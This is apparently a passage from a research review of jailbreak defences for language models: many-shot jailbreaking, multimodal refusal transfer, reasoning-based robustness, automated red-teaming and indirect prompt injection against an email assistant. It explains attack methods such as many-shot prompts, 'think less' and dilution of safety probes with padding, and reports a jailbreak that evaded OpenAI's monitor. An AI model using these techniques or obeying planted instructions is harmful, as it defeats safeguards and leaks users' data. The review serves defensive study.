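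Anthropic announced that the drop to 2% came from a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt", similar to one it used to detect questions about elections and add context to them. But the experiment in the paper involved only modification. Every prompt got both warnings, and no classifier decided which prompts needed them. The 2% is therefore evidence for the warnings, but it does not measure how well a classifier would find the attacks.

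A classifier would still be useful if warnings make the model worse at ordinary tasks, because the developer could add them only to suspicious prompts. Anthropic did not measure this effect and left it for future work. This gap matters because a warning that the user may be trying to trick the model could easily make it refuse more harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on both the cost and the reason for the difference between 54% and 2%. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds a single fixed example of a refused request. They tried it in three places on Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 harmful dialogues and requests from HarmBench:

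| Position of the refusal example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% |
| Before the dialogues | 58.0% |
| Among the dialogues | 42.5% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% |

Anthropic put all of its refusal examples before the dialogues, but put one of its two warnings after the request. This difference in position could explain much of the gap between the two defenses' results. Anthropic did not test the two warnings separately, so their wording may also have mattered.

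SafeEnd also had only small side effects. On two tests of harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one and from 8.0% to 8.4% on the other. Scores on two tests of long-document skills fell by less than one percentage point for each of the four models tested. This suggests that adding text after the request can defend a model without making it much less useful, though a general warning might have different side effects from a refusal example.

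Chen and colleagues also report how often the attack worked on newer models without the added example. With 32 dialogues, it succeeded on 10.2% of HarmBench requests for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. These models resisted the attack much better than the small ones did, but their developers had not eliminated the problem.

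The exact rates call for some caution. For Qwen2.5-7B with 32 dialogues, the paper reports an undefended rate of 39.5% in its main results and 22% in a later test. The drop to about 4% is large from either rate.

### Meta's more successful fine-tuning

In July 2024, Meta reported a much better result from fine-tuning than Anthropic had. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained its models on examples of safe answers that follow unsafe dialogues. It found this effectively neutralised attacks of up to 256 dialogues, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

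Meta published its comparison for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and did not report whether the training changed the slope. If C increased enough, an attack with 256 dialogues could fail even with the same slope.

Results from outside Meta are less encouraging, at least for the 8-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues often jailbroke it with fewer than 50 dialogues, as did Ackerman and Panickssery. The training may have worked less well on the small model, or may not have carried over to dialogues written by other people.

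Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point to another limit in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, the model resisted harmful dialogues better, but long runs of harmless dialogues weakened its refusals more than they had before. The prompts also contained an instruction that encouraged the model to comply, so their length was not the only thing weakening its refusals. Still, training a model to ignore harmful examples does not help much if attackers can use harmless ones instead. The result also means that imitation of harmful answers cannot fully explain why long prompts weaken refusals.

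### Combining fine-tuning with input cleaning

Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's own. A developer can strip these markers from user input, which is called input sanitisation. An attacker then has to label the invented turns some other way, and the model may be less likely to treat them as its own past answers.

Ackerman and Panickssery combined this with fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. (Nina Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study.) They used about 4,000 training examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a good answer, half of them with the real markers and half with made-up labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

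They then tested the longest attacks that fitted into 8,192 tokens, which meant 48 dialogues for most test sets. The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, found appropriate:

| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, used in training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
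| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults to the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The insults and the test items from the first source were new to the model, but it had trained on others of the same kind. The other two sets came from sources not used in training.

Either cleaning or fine-tuning alone was nearly enough for harmful requests, but only fine-tuning dealt with the insults. The stronger evidence for using both comes from the probabilities the model gave to harmful answers. With both defences, longer prompts no longer made harmful answers more likely on three of the four test sets. On the fourth, harmful requests from the training source, they still did, but the increase was only about 60% as steep as with cleaning alone.

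The combination did not damage ordinary learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model up to 64 examples, each pairing a string of ones and zeros with a sequence of the words "odds" and "evens", without explaining the rule. The fine-tuned model worked out the pattern as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful, and its scores on a standard conversation test did not change significantly.

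Fine-tuning made the style of the model's replies slightly worse. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies from long, ordinary conversations side by side, it chose the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. When replies were judged one at a time, the fine-tuned model's were just as appropriate.

Fine-tuning flattened the slope here, though it had not for Anthropic. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the training examples with made-up labels, because without them the model did not do well beyond its training set. A simpler difference between the studies is the length of the attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 dialogues for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested on up to 48. Anthropic trained on up to 10 and tested on up to 30. Fine-tuning quite possibly protects a model only up to the attack lengths it was trained on,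 in which case both results are right.

In the only projection beyond the tested lengths, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on the first set of harmful requests at about 256 dialogues, or 32,000 tokens. They found this somewhat reassuring because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projected attack would fill only a quarter of the window. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might raise the limit, but they did not test this.

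Input cleaning may also work less well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it succeeded partly because Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. Anthropic's results support this. When its researchers replaced the usual labels in attacks on Claude 2.0, the attacks became slightly more effective. The model's internal representations of the made-up labels also grew more like those of the real ones as the prompt went on.

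### Beyond the original attack

Reworded attacks are the easiest variation to defend against. Ackerman and Panickssery's model still resisted harmful requests from two new sources and attacks with randomly chosen labels. Anthropic's warnings do not mention dialogues or labels, so changing the format should not make them much less effective, although Anthropic did not check this.

None of these studies tested a defence on images or speech. A many-shot prompt could contain pictures of dialogues instead of typed ones, and input cleaning that only strips text markers would not affect the pictures. Adding text after the request is more likely to work against image and speech prompts, because it does not depend on the format of the earlier content.

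There is stronger evidence that adding text to the prompt works across different kinds of harm than that fine-tuning does. Anthropic's warnings apparently worked across its four categories, and Chen and colleagues got similar results with SafeEnd on two broad collections of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only the two kinds of bad behaviour they had trained the model against, answering harmful questions and insulting the user, so their results don't show whether the protection extends to other kinds.

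SafeEnd is also the only one of these defences with results against quite different attacks. Chen and colleagues tested it on two methods that spread an attack over several turns of conversation, one of which had succeeded on every AdvBench request with GPT-4o. With the refusal example in place, both methods had a 0% success rate on all four models and both sets of requests. If these results hold, SafeEnd protects against much more than many-shot jailbreaking. But 16 results of exactly 0% are unusual, particularly when the many-shot attack that inspired the defence still succeeded about 4% of the time, so other researchers should repeat the test.

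The largest remaining gap is the lack of testing against attackers who know the defence. Anthropic published the wording of its warnings, and Chen and colleagues published their code, but neither team let an attacker study the added text and look for a way round it. They also did not test requests scattered in pieces through a long input, which Anthropic's later classifiers had to handle, or compare added text with giving the model more time to reason, which OpenAI later tried. On this evidence, Anthropic's warnings are a targeted fix that needs few resources. Its fine-tuning did not fix even the attack it targeted, since a long enough version still worked.

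## OpenAI models since 2024: whether refusals carry over to speech and images

Most fixes for many-shot jailbreaking targeted a single known attack. Developers would have much less work to do if a model that learned to refuse a request in text also refused it in every other form. OpenAI's tests since 2024 suggest that refusals of plain requests carry over well to speech and probably to images. However, text jailbreaks also worked in speech, and attackers who could adapt kept finding ways to get around the model's refusals.

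### The same requests, typed and spoken

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, handles text, images and sound in a single neural network. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that it responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. The model takes in audio directly, without a transcript, so refusals it learned from text must also work on sound.

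OpenAI checked this by turning its text safety tests into speech. Voice Engine, the company's speech generator, read each prompt aloud, GPT-4o answered, and an automatic grader judged a transcript of the answer:

| Result | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
| Answers that did not refuse too much | 81% | 82% |

Both columns use the same prompts, so the main difference between them is the form of the input. Unsafe answers rose only from 5% with text to 7% with speech. The second row shows that GPT-4o did not stay safe in speech by refusing more requests of every kind.

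OpenAI's test used clear synthetic voices, and the company acknowledged that real users speak with different intonation, in noisy rooms and over other people. It found no difference in safety across 27 English voices from many countries. It did see anecdotal signs that the model was less safe with background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions, all of which an attacker can easily produce.

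*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024) describes a small outside test through the ChatGPT phone app. The model refused harmful questions that were simply read aloud, which agrees with OpenAI's result and with what *VoxSafeBench* later found for leading speech models. But a text jailbreak could still work when spoken. For questions about illegal activity, one technique succeeded 100% of the time when typed and 80% when spoken. This makes sense, because a jailbreak that depends on its wording keeps that wording when someone reads it aloud.

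### Safeguards around the voice

More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from March to June 2024. The early groups used an internal tool and versions of the model with few or no safeguards. The last group, of 65 people, held real-time conversations through the phone app. OpenAI turned the red-teamers' findings into tests and, in some cases, new training data.

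OpenAI also transcribed users' speech and the model's replies and ran its existing moderation classifier on both. The filter blocks replies in certain high-severity categories. Like any text filter, it misses what a transcript leaves out, such as that the speaker sounds like a child. OpenAI had used much the same method on GPT-4V, where it extracted the text from images.

OpenAI made its rules on erotic and violent content stricter for speech than for text, reasoning that such material may be more evocative or harmful when spoken. A filter checks the transcript of what the user said and blocks the reply if the user asked for such material.

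Speech output also created a risk that text models do not have. GPT-4o can imitate a voice from a short clip, which would be useful for fraud, and in rare cases during testing it began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded in two ways:

- It trained the model on examples that use only a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors.
- It built a classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset while the model is speaking, and stops the reply if they don't match.

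In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. The test clips included other preset voices, human recordings, and cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The tests did not include an attacker searching for a voice close enough to a preset to avoid detection. The classifier is still the broadest of the speech safeguards, because it checks the output, however the user obtained the voice.

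OpenAI extended its rule against identifying people in photographs to cover voice recordings. GPT-4o should refuse to name a speaker from the voice alone, but it should name the author of a famous quotation. If a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, for example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln. The released model correctly refused 98% of the time, up from 83% in an early version, and correctly answered questions about quotations 83% of the time, up from 70%.

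The rule against ungrounded inferences carried over less well to speech. GPT-4o should refuse to judge how intelligent a speaker is, but it may give a hedged answer about an accent. It handled such questions correctly 84% of the time, up from 60% in the early version. GPT-4V had refused all requests for ungrounded inferences about images, but that test was easier because refusal was always correct.

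### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024 OpenAI published a new method of safety training called deliberative alignment, which it used on its o-series reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. The method teaches them to recall OpenAI's written safety policy in that passage and to work out what it requires:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without safety examples.
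2. It gives this model a prompt together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and asks it to reason about the policy before it answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. The model now has to recall the policy from memory.
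5. In a round of reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and a judge with access to the policy rewards answers that comply. The judge does not see the reasoning, so the model gets no direct reward for reasoning that merely looks good.

Deliberative alignment is similar to Meta's earlier training of Llama 2 to act on a safety instruction that was no longer in the prompt. It also trains the model on the reasoning that connects the rule to the answer.

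That reasoning might make the method work better on new kinds of input. Suppose a model must refuse to give out a plum cake recipe, and a user uploads a photo of the cake and asks how to make it. A model that has only learned to refuse typed requests may not connect the photo with those examples. A model that reasons can first write that the picture shows a plum cake and that the user wants the recipe. It can then apply the policy, which covers the recipe in any format, to that written description.

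This depends on the model describing the picture correctly and noticing that the policy is relevant, and it may fail at either. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, which is not an OpenAI model, can take account of a dangerous object and still ignore the danger.

### Why OpenAI tested longer reasoning

If reasoning helps a model apply its policy, more reasoning might make it safer. OpenAI's researchers tested this in a study of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compared the idea with adversarial training, the usual defence, in which a developer trains a model on attacks. Adversarial training looks for the model f that minimises:

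average of max<sub>t in T</sub> L(f(t(x)), y)

- x is an ordinary input and y is the correct response to it.
- T is the set of changes that an attacker might make to the input, and t is one of them.
- L measures how far the model's response is from the correct one.

The developer finds the most damaging change to each input and trains the model to respond correctly anyway. The weakness of this method is that, unlike longer reasoning, it requires the developer to list the possible attacks (T) in advance. If nobody thought to include photographs of written requests, the training does not cover them.

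Zaremba and colleagues therefore did not train the models against the attacks in the study. They only varied how long the models reasoned.

### Where longer reasoning helped

The clearest results came from arithmetic. The prompt contained an instruction to ignore everything in a marked passage, followed by a maths question. The attacker filled the passage with a many-shot attack, a long run of examples with wrong answers. In one version every answer was 42, and in the others it was the correct answer plus one or times seven.

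Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In the version that multiplied by seven, the success rate first rose and then fell, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern at all.

This is encouraging because reasoning worked against an attack that Anthropic's fine-tuning had only delayed. But the test was easier to defend against than a real many-shot jailbreak, because the prompt labelled the passage the model should ignore. It was closer to an AI agent reading a web page on which someone has planted instructions. Zaremba and colleagues tested that too, and longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

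They also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests. For each request, they averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of answers, which is roughly the result for an attacker who knew in advance which jailbreaks work best. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

In the image experiments, a version of o1 that accepts images had to name the object in a picture. One set contained natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and another contained pictures whose pixels other researchers had slightly changed to fool Google's Bard chatbot. More reasoning generally improved accuracy on both sets.

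It also improved accuracy on the unaltered versions of the Bard pictures, so part of the gain came from better image recognition. The pictures contained no harmful requests and were not designed to fool o1. The experiment supports the idea that reasoning helps a model recognise what is in an image, which it must do before it can refuse, but it did not test whether the model would refuse.

Forty human red-teamers provided a more realistic test. They attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each level against the 80 prompts that had worked on the other four:

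| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the work an attacker had to do, but the red-teamers still reached their target at every level. The benefit was probably a little smaller than the middle column shows, because the lowest level was tested only on prompts that had beaten more reasoning, and the highest level only on prompts that had beaten less.

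### Where it did not help

More reasoning made no clear difference to many-shot attacks with harmful requests. These attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with the original requests, and up to 25% when Zaremba and colleagues rephrased the requests in the past tense. The researchers blame ambiguity in the policy. In one example, the model explained how people had plagiarised academic work in earlier years. The grader counted this as a failure, but the researchers found nothing illegal in the answer.

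An automated attacker exploited the same ambiguity. It had up to 25 tries at each harmful topic and learned from its failures. At every level of reasoning, it succeeded within a few tries, often by removing the harmful intent from the question. In one case, it turned a request for help hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy.

The researchers' explanation is plausible for these examples, since the model should answer the rewritten question if it is harmless. But someone who can get useful information by asking a vaguer question has still got round the safeguard, and reasoning about a policy can't fill a gap in it. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about clear rules than about the grey areas where many real jailbreaks occur.

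Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. A "think less" attack gets the model to cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Developers can monitor for it because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. A model can also get stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, which the researchers call "nerd sniping". At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical cases. Very long reasoning can therefore indicate a problem, even though giving a model more time helps on average.

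*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning can also make smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But when the attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely cause is that a model can mention harmful details while it considers whether to refuse, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. The benefit therefore depends partly on whether the developer shows users the reasoning.

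*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If this is right, models that are already robust gain the most, and a model that wasn't trained on image attacks gains little from reasoning longer about them. The paper recommends at least light training on attacked data first. Reasoning would then supplement training on specific attacks, and developers would still have to guess some of those attacks in advance.

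### Image scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes image tests that the company had introduced shortly before with ChatGPT agent. Each test combines text and an image in a request that OpenAI's policy disallows, and the score is the share of outputs that were not unsafe. GPT-5's reasoning model generally scored slightly higher than its predecessor, o3. The faster model, which answers without long reasoning, scored about the same as GPT-4o or slightly higher.

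OpenAI ran the same tests on later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives these scores, in which Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6:

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
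| GPT-5.5 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.9% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.6% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

All the scores are high, and there is no steady trend. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, unsafe outputs on extremism rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. OpenAI describes the declines in score as minor and not statistically significant. The table does not give the number of test items, so readers cannot check this.

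The image scores are not directly comparable with the text scores in the same card, because OpenAI made the text test deliberately hard by building it around cases that its existing models had handled badly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.9% on self-harm with images and 94.5% with text, and it also did better with images on hate, extremism and sexual content, but this does not mean that images are safer. GPT-4o's speech test is much better evidence on whether refusals carry over, because it used the same prompts in speech and text. The image scores show that the models rarely fail on these particular requests, but not how often they would fail on the same requests in writing.

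Comparisons over time are also difficult. OpenAI's 2023 figures for GPT-4V counted refusals, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 and its successors with safe-completions, a method that rewards safe answers even if the model does not refuse. For example, when a user asks about a subject with both harmless and harmful uses, the model may give general information and leave out the dangerous detail. This would count as a failure in a test that measured refusals.

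OpenAI has replaced its text tests too, because recent models scored almost perfectly on the old ones. It warns that most scores from different system cards shouldn't be compared directly, because its policies, graders and data have changed. Even an older model's scores in a new card may differ from the original figures, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each model.

OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 text tests on the model without the filters used in ChatGPT. In the card, OpenAI does not specify whether the image tests also excluded them, but they probably did, since both tests appear in the same chapter on model safety. By contrast, GPT-4V got its perfect score on screenshots with the help of a separate refusal system.

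GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra also have new classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. These classifiers mainly cover sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In principle they should work regardless of the request's format, but the image table has no results for either subject.

None of these scores estimates how often images lead to policy violations in ordinary use. OpenAI makes such estimates for text by taking real conversations with the previous model, having the new model write its own final reply, and counting the violations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. It excluded conversations with images or other media.

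### An outside test of text and images

In 2026, a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai tested several companies' models with both ordinary safety tests and deliberate attacks (Ma, Wang and colleagues, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*). On the ordinary tests, 91.59% of GPT-5.2's answers were safe with text and 92.14% with images and text together, the highest scores of the models tested.

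The two figures are close, as one would expect if safety had carried over, but the text and image tests used different material. For instance, the text average includes a test of social bias, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests.

OpenAI's own image scores for GPT-5.2 were between 98.6% and 99.8%, well above the Fudan result. Much of the gap is probably because the tests cover different kinds of danger. OpenAI's four categories cover requests that its policy clearly forbids. Ma and colleagues included memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, where some scores fell as low as 44%. They also found that models would give dangerous, usable details about an image when presenting the answer as neutral analysis.

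The models did well on *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, the test with the rooftop photograph, on which most models had done badly in 2024. This is progress on a problem that text filters cannot solve. The progress may not extend to every such danger, since in 2026 Xiao and colleagues still found frequent failures when the risk was only in the image.

GPT-5.2's answers to image attacks were safe 97.24% of the time, better than its score on the ordinary image tests, so adding an attack to a test does not necessarily make it harder for a strong model. An attack usually hides a request that is plainly harmful once the model has worked out what it says, and GPT-5.2 seems to be good at working this out. A meme, however, can be harmful without containing a hidden request.

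Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL did much worse, giving safe answers only about 60% of the time on one collection of image jailbreaks. Gemini 3 Pro had come second on the ordinary text tests, with 88.06%, so its good performance on text did not carry over to image attacks. Models often failed in long conversations, where their refusals weakened over several turns, or when role-play and complicated formatting obscured the request.

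Text attacks showed a similar pattern. The models often resisted fixed templates but were highly vulnerable to automated attackers that split a harmful goal into smaller steps over several turns.

### Why fixed tests and adaptive attackers disagree

GPT-5 averaged 0.98 out of 1 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), a comparison based on public text tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model by inserting known jailbreaks into harmful requests, and between 99.5% and 99.9% of its answers were not unsafe.

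The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's own refusals without making its answers less capable. OpenAI's output monitor flagged the results, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the model's system card. The institute had help that ordinary attackers lack, including details of how the monitor worked and the monitor's chains of thought. Microsoft's red team found GPT-5 highly resistant to generic jailbreaks in a single message, but tailored attacks over several turns occasionally worked with a lot of effort.

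These findings are consistent with the high scores. A fixed test measures how often prompts written in advance succeed, while an adaptive attacker discards failures, revises near misses, and needs only one success. When red-teamers tested o1-preview at the highest level of reasoning, for example, they needed 22.6 attempts per success, so about 4% of attempts worked. That would be a test score of 96% safe, but a patient attacker could succeed in an afternoon or less.

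Developers can also train on attacks like those in a public test, and a model may then do well because the attacks are familiar. OpenAI has moved to harder tests partly because the old ones no longer distinguished between its models. For GPT-5.6, it used attackers that probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation, using strategies from OpenAI's own red-teaming. It reported the model's worst-case performance. The tests left out the production safeguards, which OpenAI says make jailbreaks much harder.

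On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and other recent models. OpenAI treats the results as a rough guide because it is still changing the test, and the scores become less reliable as the attacker gets more attempts. For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI relies on more than the model's refusals. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain, and planned to keep searching after release.

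## Google's Gemini: safety testing with images and million-token prompts

Google designed its Gemini models from the start to take images, sound and video as well as text, and in 2024 it was one of the first developers to offer a million-token context window. A thorough safety test of such a model would cover every kind of input, very long prompts, and combinations of the two. Google has published more about images than about long prompts. In its results, several Gemini models broke safety policy less often with text but more often with images.

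*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, describes early versions that were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks and complied with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances.

### Image tests of Gemini 2.5

Google's safety policies are the same for every kind of input, so Gemini should refuse to give suicide instructions whether the user types the question or uploads a picture. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later generation, compares newer models with the Gemini 1.5 model of the same type:

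| Change from Gemini 1.5 | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

All three models did better than Gemini 1.5 with English text but worse with images. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and found no egregious failures with images. Most flagged answers across Google's tests were false alarms or minor, and the real failures mainly involved sexual or hateful material in creative writing.

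Violations may have risen because Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests, after Gemini 2.0 had refused too many. This can't be the whole explanation, because violations with images also rose in Gemini 2.0.

A group outside the development team ran a second set of tests before release. It kept its prompts from the developers, so they could not train the model to pass the tests. Violation rates were low overall but higher for images than for other inputs. The group also checked for ungrounded inferences about people in photographs, which OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse. Gemini 2.5 made fewer such inferences than Gemini 1.5, but it was more likely to make them about people with lighter skin.

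Enkrypt AI, a security company, compared attacks that used only text with attacks that added an image. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Enkrypt AI Releases Multimodal Security Findings on Google Gemini Models* gives these success rates:

| Subject and model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 52% |
| The same, 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | 18% |
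| Other harmful content, 2.5 Flash | 0% | 10.5% |
| The same, 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 4% |

Images helped attackers a great deal against Flash but hardly at all against Pro. Refusals can therefore carry over to images in one model but not in a smaller model from the same family, so developers have to test each model separately. Enkrypt has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but that would not explain why it found that images made so little difference against Pro.

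### Automated red-teaming

Google also has Gemini models attack one another. Attacker models write prompts meant to draw a harmful or unhelpful answer from the model under test. Judge models then score the answers, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts. Google steers the process with its written policies, topics in the news and past incidents. The system produces thousands of useful examples an hour, which Google turns into new tests and training data.

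The attackers found violations of the policy on dangerous content 43.5% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unhelpful answers also fell, from 8.9% to 6.1%, so the newer model did not become safer just by refusing more. The violation rate for the Flash models fell from 38.3% in version 1.5 to 25.2% in version 2.0, then rose slightly to 26.9% in version 2.5, so their progress on safety seems to have stalled between the last two versions.

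The attackers, the target and the judges are all Gemini models, so the judges may miss the same kinds of harmful answers that the target fails to identify as harmful. The attackers also write in ordinary language, so the results are much better evidence about typed requests than about images.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. Long context windows increase the risk because users can give the model more material they have not read.

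Google tested this with an assistant that could summarise a user's emails and send new ones. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to forward private information from the user's earlier conversation. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant sent the information to the attacker, the attack succeeded. Google used three automated methods to write the instructions:

- Actor Critic has a second model suggest instructions and revise them according to how likely they are to work on the target.
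- Beam Search starts with a plain request and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise the chance of success.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries creative scenarios such as role-play, and sees only the target's written answers.

For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial training against these injections, teaching the model to respond to an attack by summarising the email as usual. In this kind of training, the developer generally searches for new attacks on the trained model after each round, because the model might have learned to recognise only the old ones.

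Google measured success on 500 simulated conversations that it had not used to develop the attacks. Each contained an invented passport number. The table gives the result for the best instructions that each method found:

| Method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
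| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.5 resisted every method better than Gemini 1.5 did, and Google credits the adversarial training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not have this training, improved against two methods but became more vulnerable to TAP. According to Google, this is because a more capable model is also better at following an attacker's elaborate scenario. General progress in AI therefore does not reliably make models more resistant to these attacks.

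Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. The results in the table fit that claim, but an attacker who picked the best of the three methods would still succeed 53.6% of the time against 2.5 Flash and 63.8% against 2.5 Pro. Actor Critic and Beam Search use the target's internal probabilities, which most real attackers can't see. TAP doesn't need them, so it is probably the most realistic of the three. It is also the only method that worked less well on Pro than on Flash, although Google concludes that Pro is less resistant overall.

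These results are unusually informative about adaptive attackers because each method searches for weaknesses in the model it attacks. They also show that the training works against new wording. But Google developed or adapted all three methods itself. It also tested only one kind of theft through one channel, so the results do not show whether the training protects against instructions hidden in a picture or instructions to do something other than leak a passport number.

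A later outside test suggests that the problem has persisted. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), researchers developed injections against GPT-5.1 and tried them on other models. The injections succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4% on GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4. Injections tuned to Gemini itself would probably succeed even more often. The most effective ones imitated authoritative sources, such as compliance policies and internal memos. Gemini 3 Pro was also the only model in the test that carried out openly malicious requests without any jailbreak. Google did not build Gemini 3 Pro by fine-tuning an earlier model, so its training against injections may differ from Gemini 2.5's.

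Google combines training with safeguards in the products around Gemini and separate models that detect malicious instructions. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive, which is more realistic than trying to stop them all.

### Finding harmful requests in long prompts

Google tested an attack that fills the prompt with a single repeated character, which can make a model break off and print passages from its training data. In 3,750 attempts, Gemini 2.5 models broke off about 59% of the time. Only about 0.2% of the resulting text matched the training data, and much of that was standard computer code or web text. The attack tests privacy, so it shows little about whether long prompts can weaken refusals, as they do in many-shot jailbreaking.

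In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that run on the main model's internal activations. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. But probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

In a hypothetical example, a probe scores each token and flags a prompt if the average score is above zero. A 100-token prompt contains 10 suspicious tokens that score 20 each, and the other 90 score −1 each. The average is (200 − 90)/100, or 1.1, so the probe flags the prompt. If the attacker adds harmless text, also scoring −1 per token, until the prompt has 10,000 tokens, the average falls to about −0.98 and the probe misses it. The same kind of dilution weakened the text filters in *LongGuard*.

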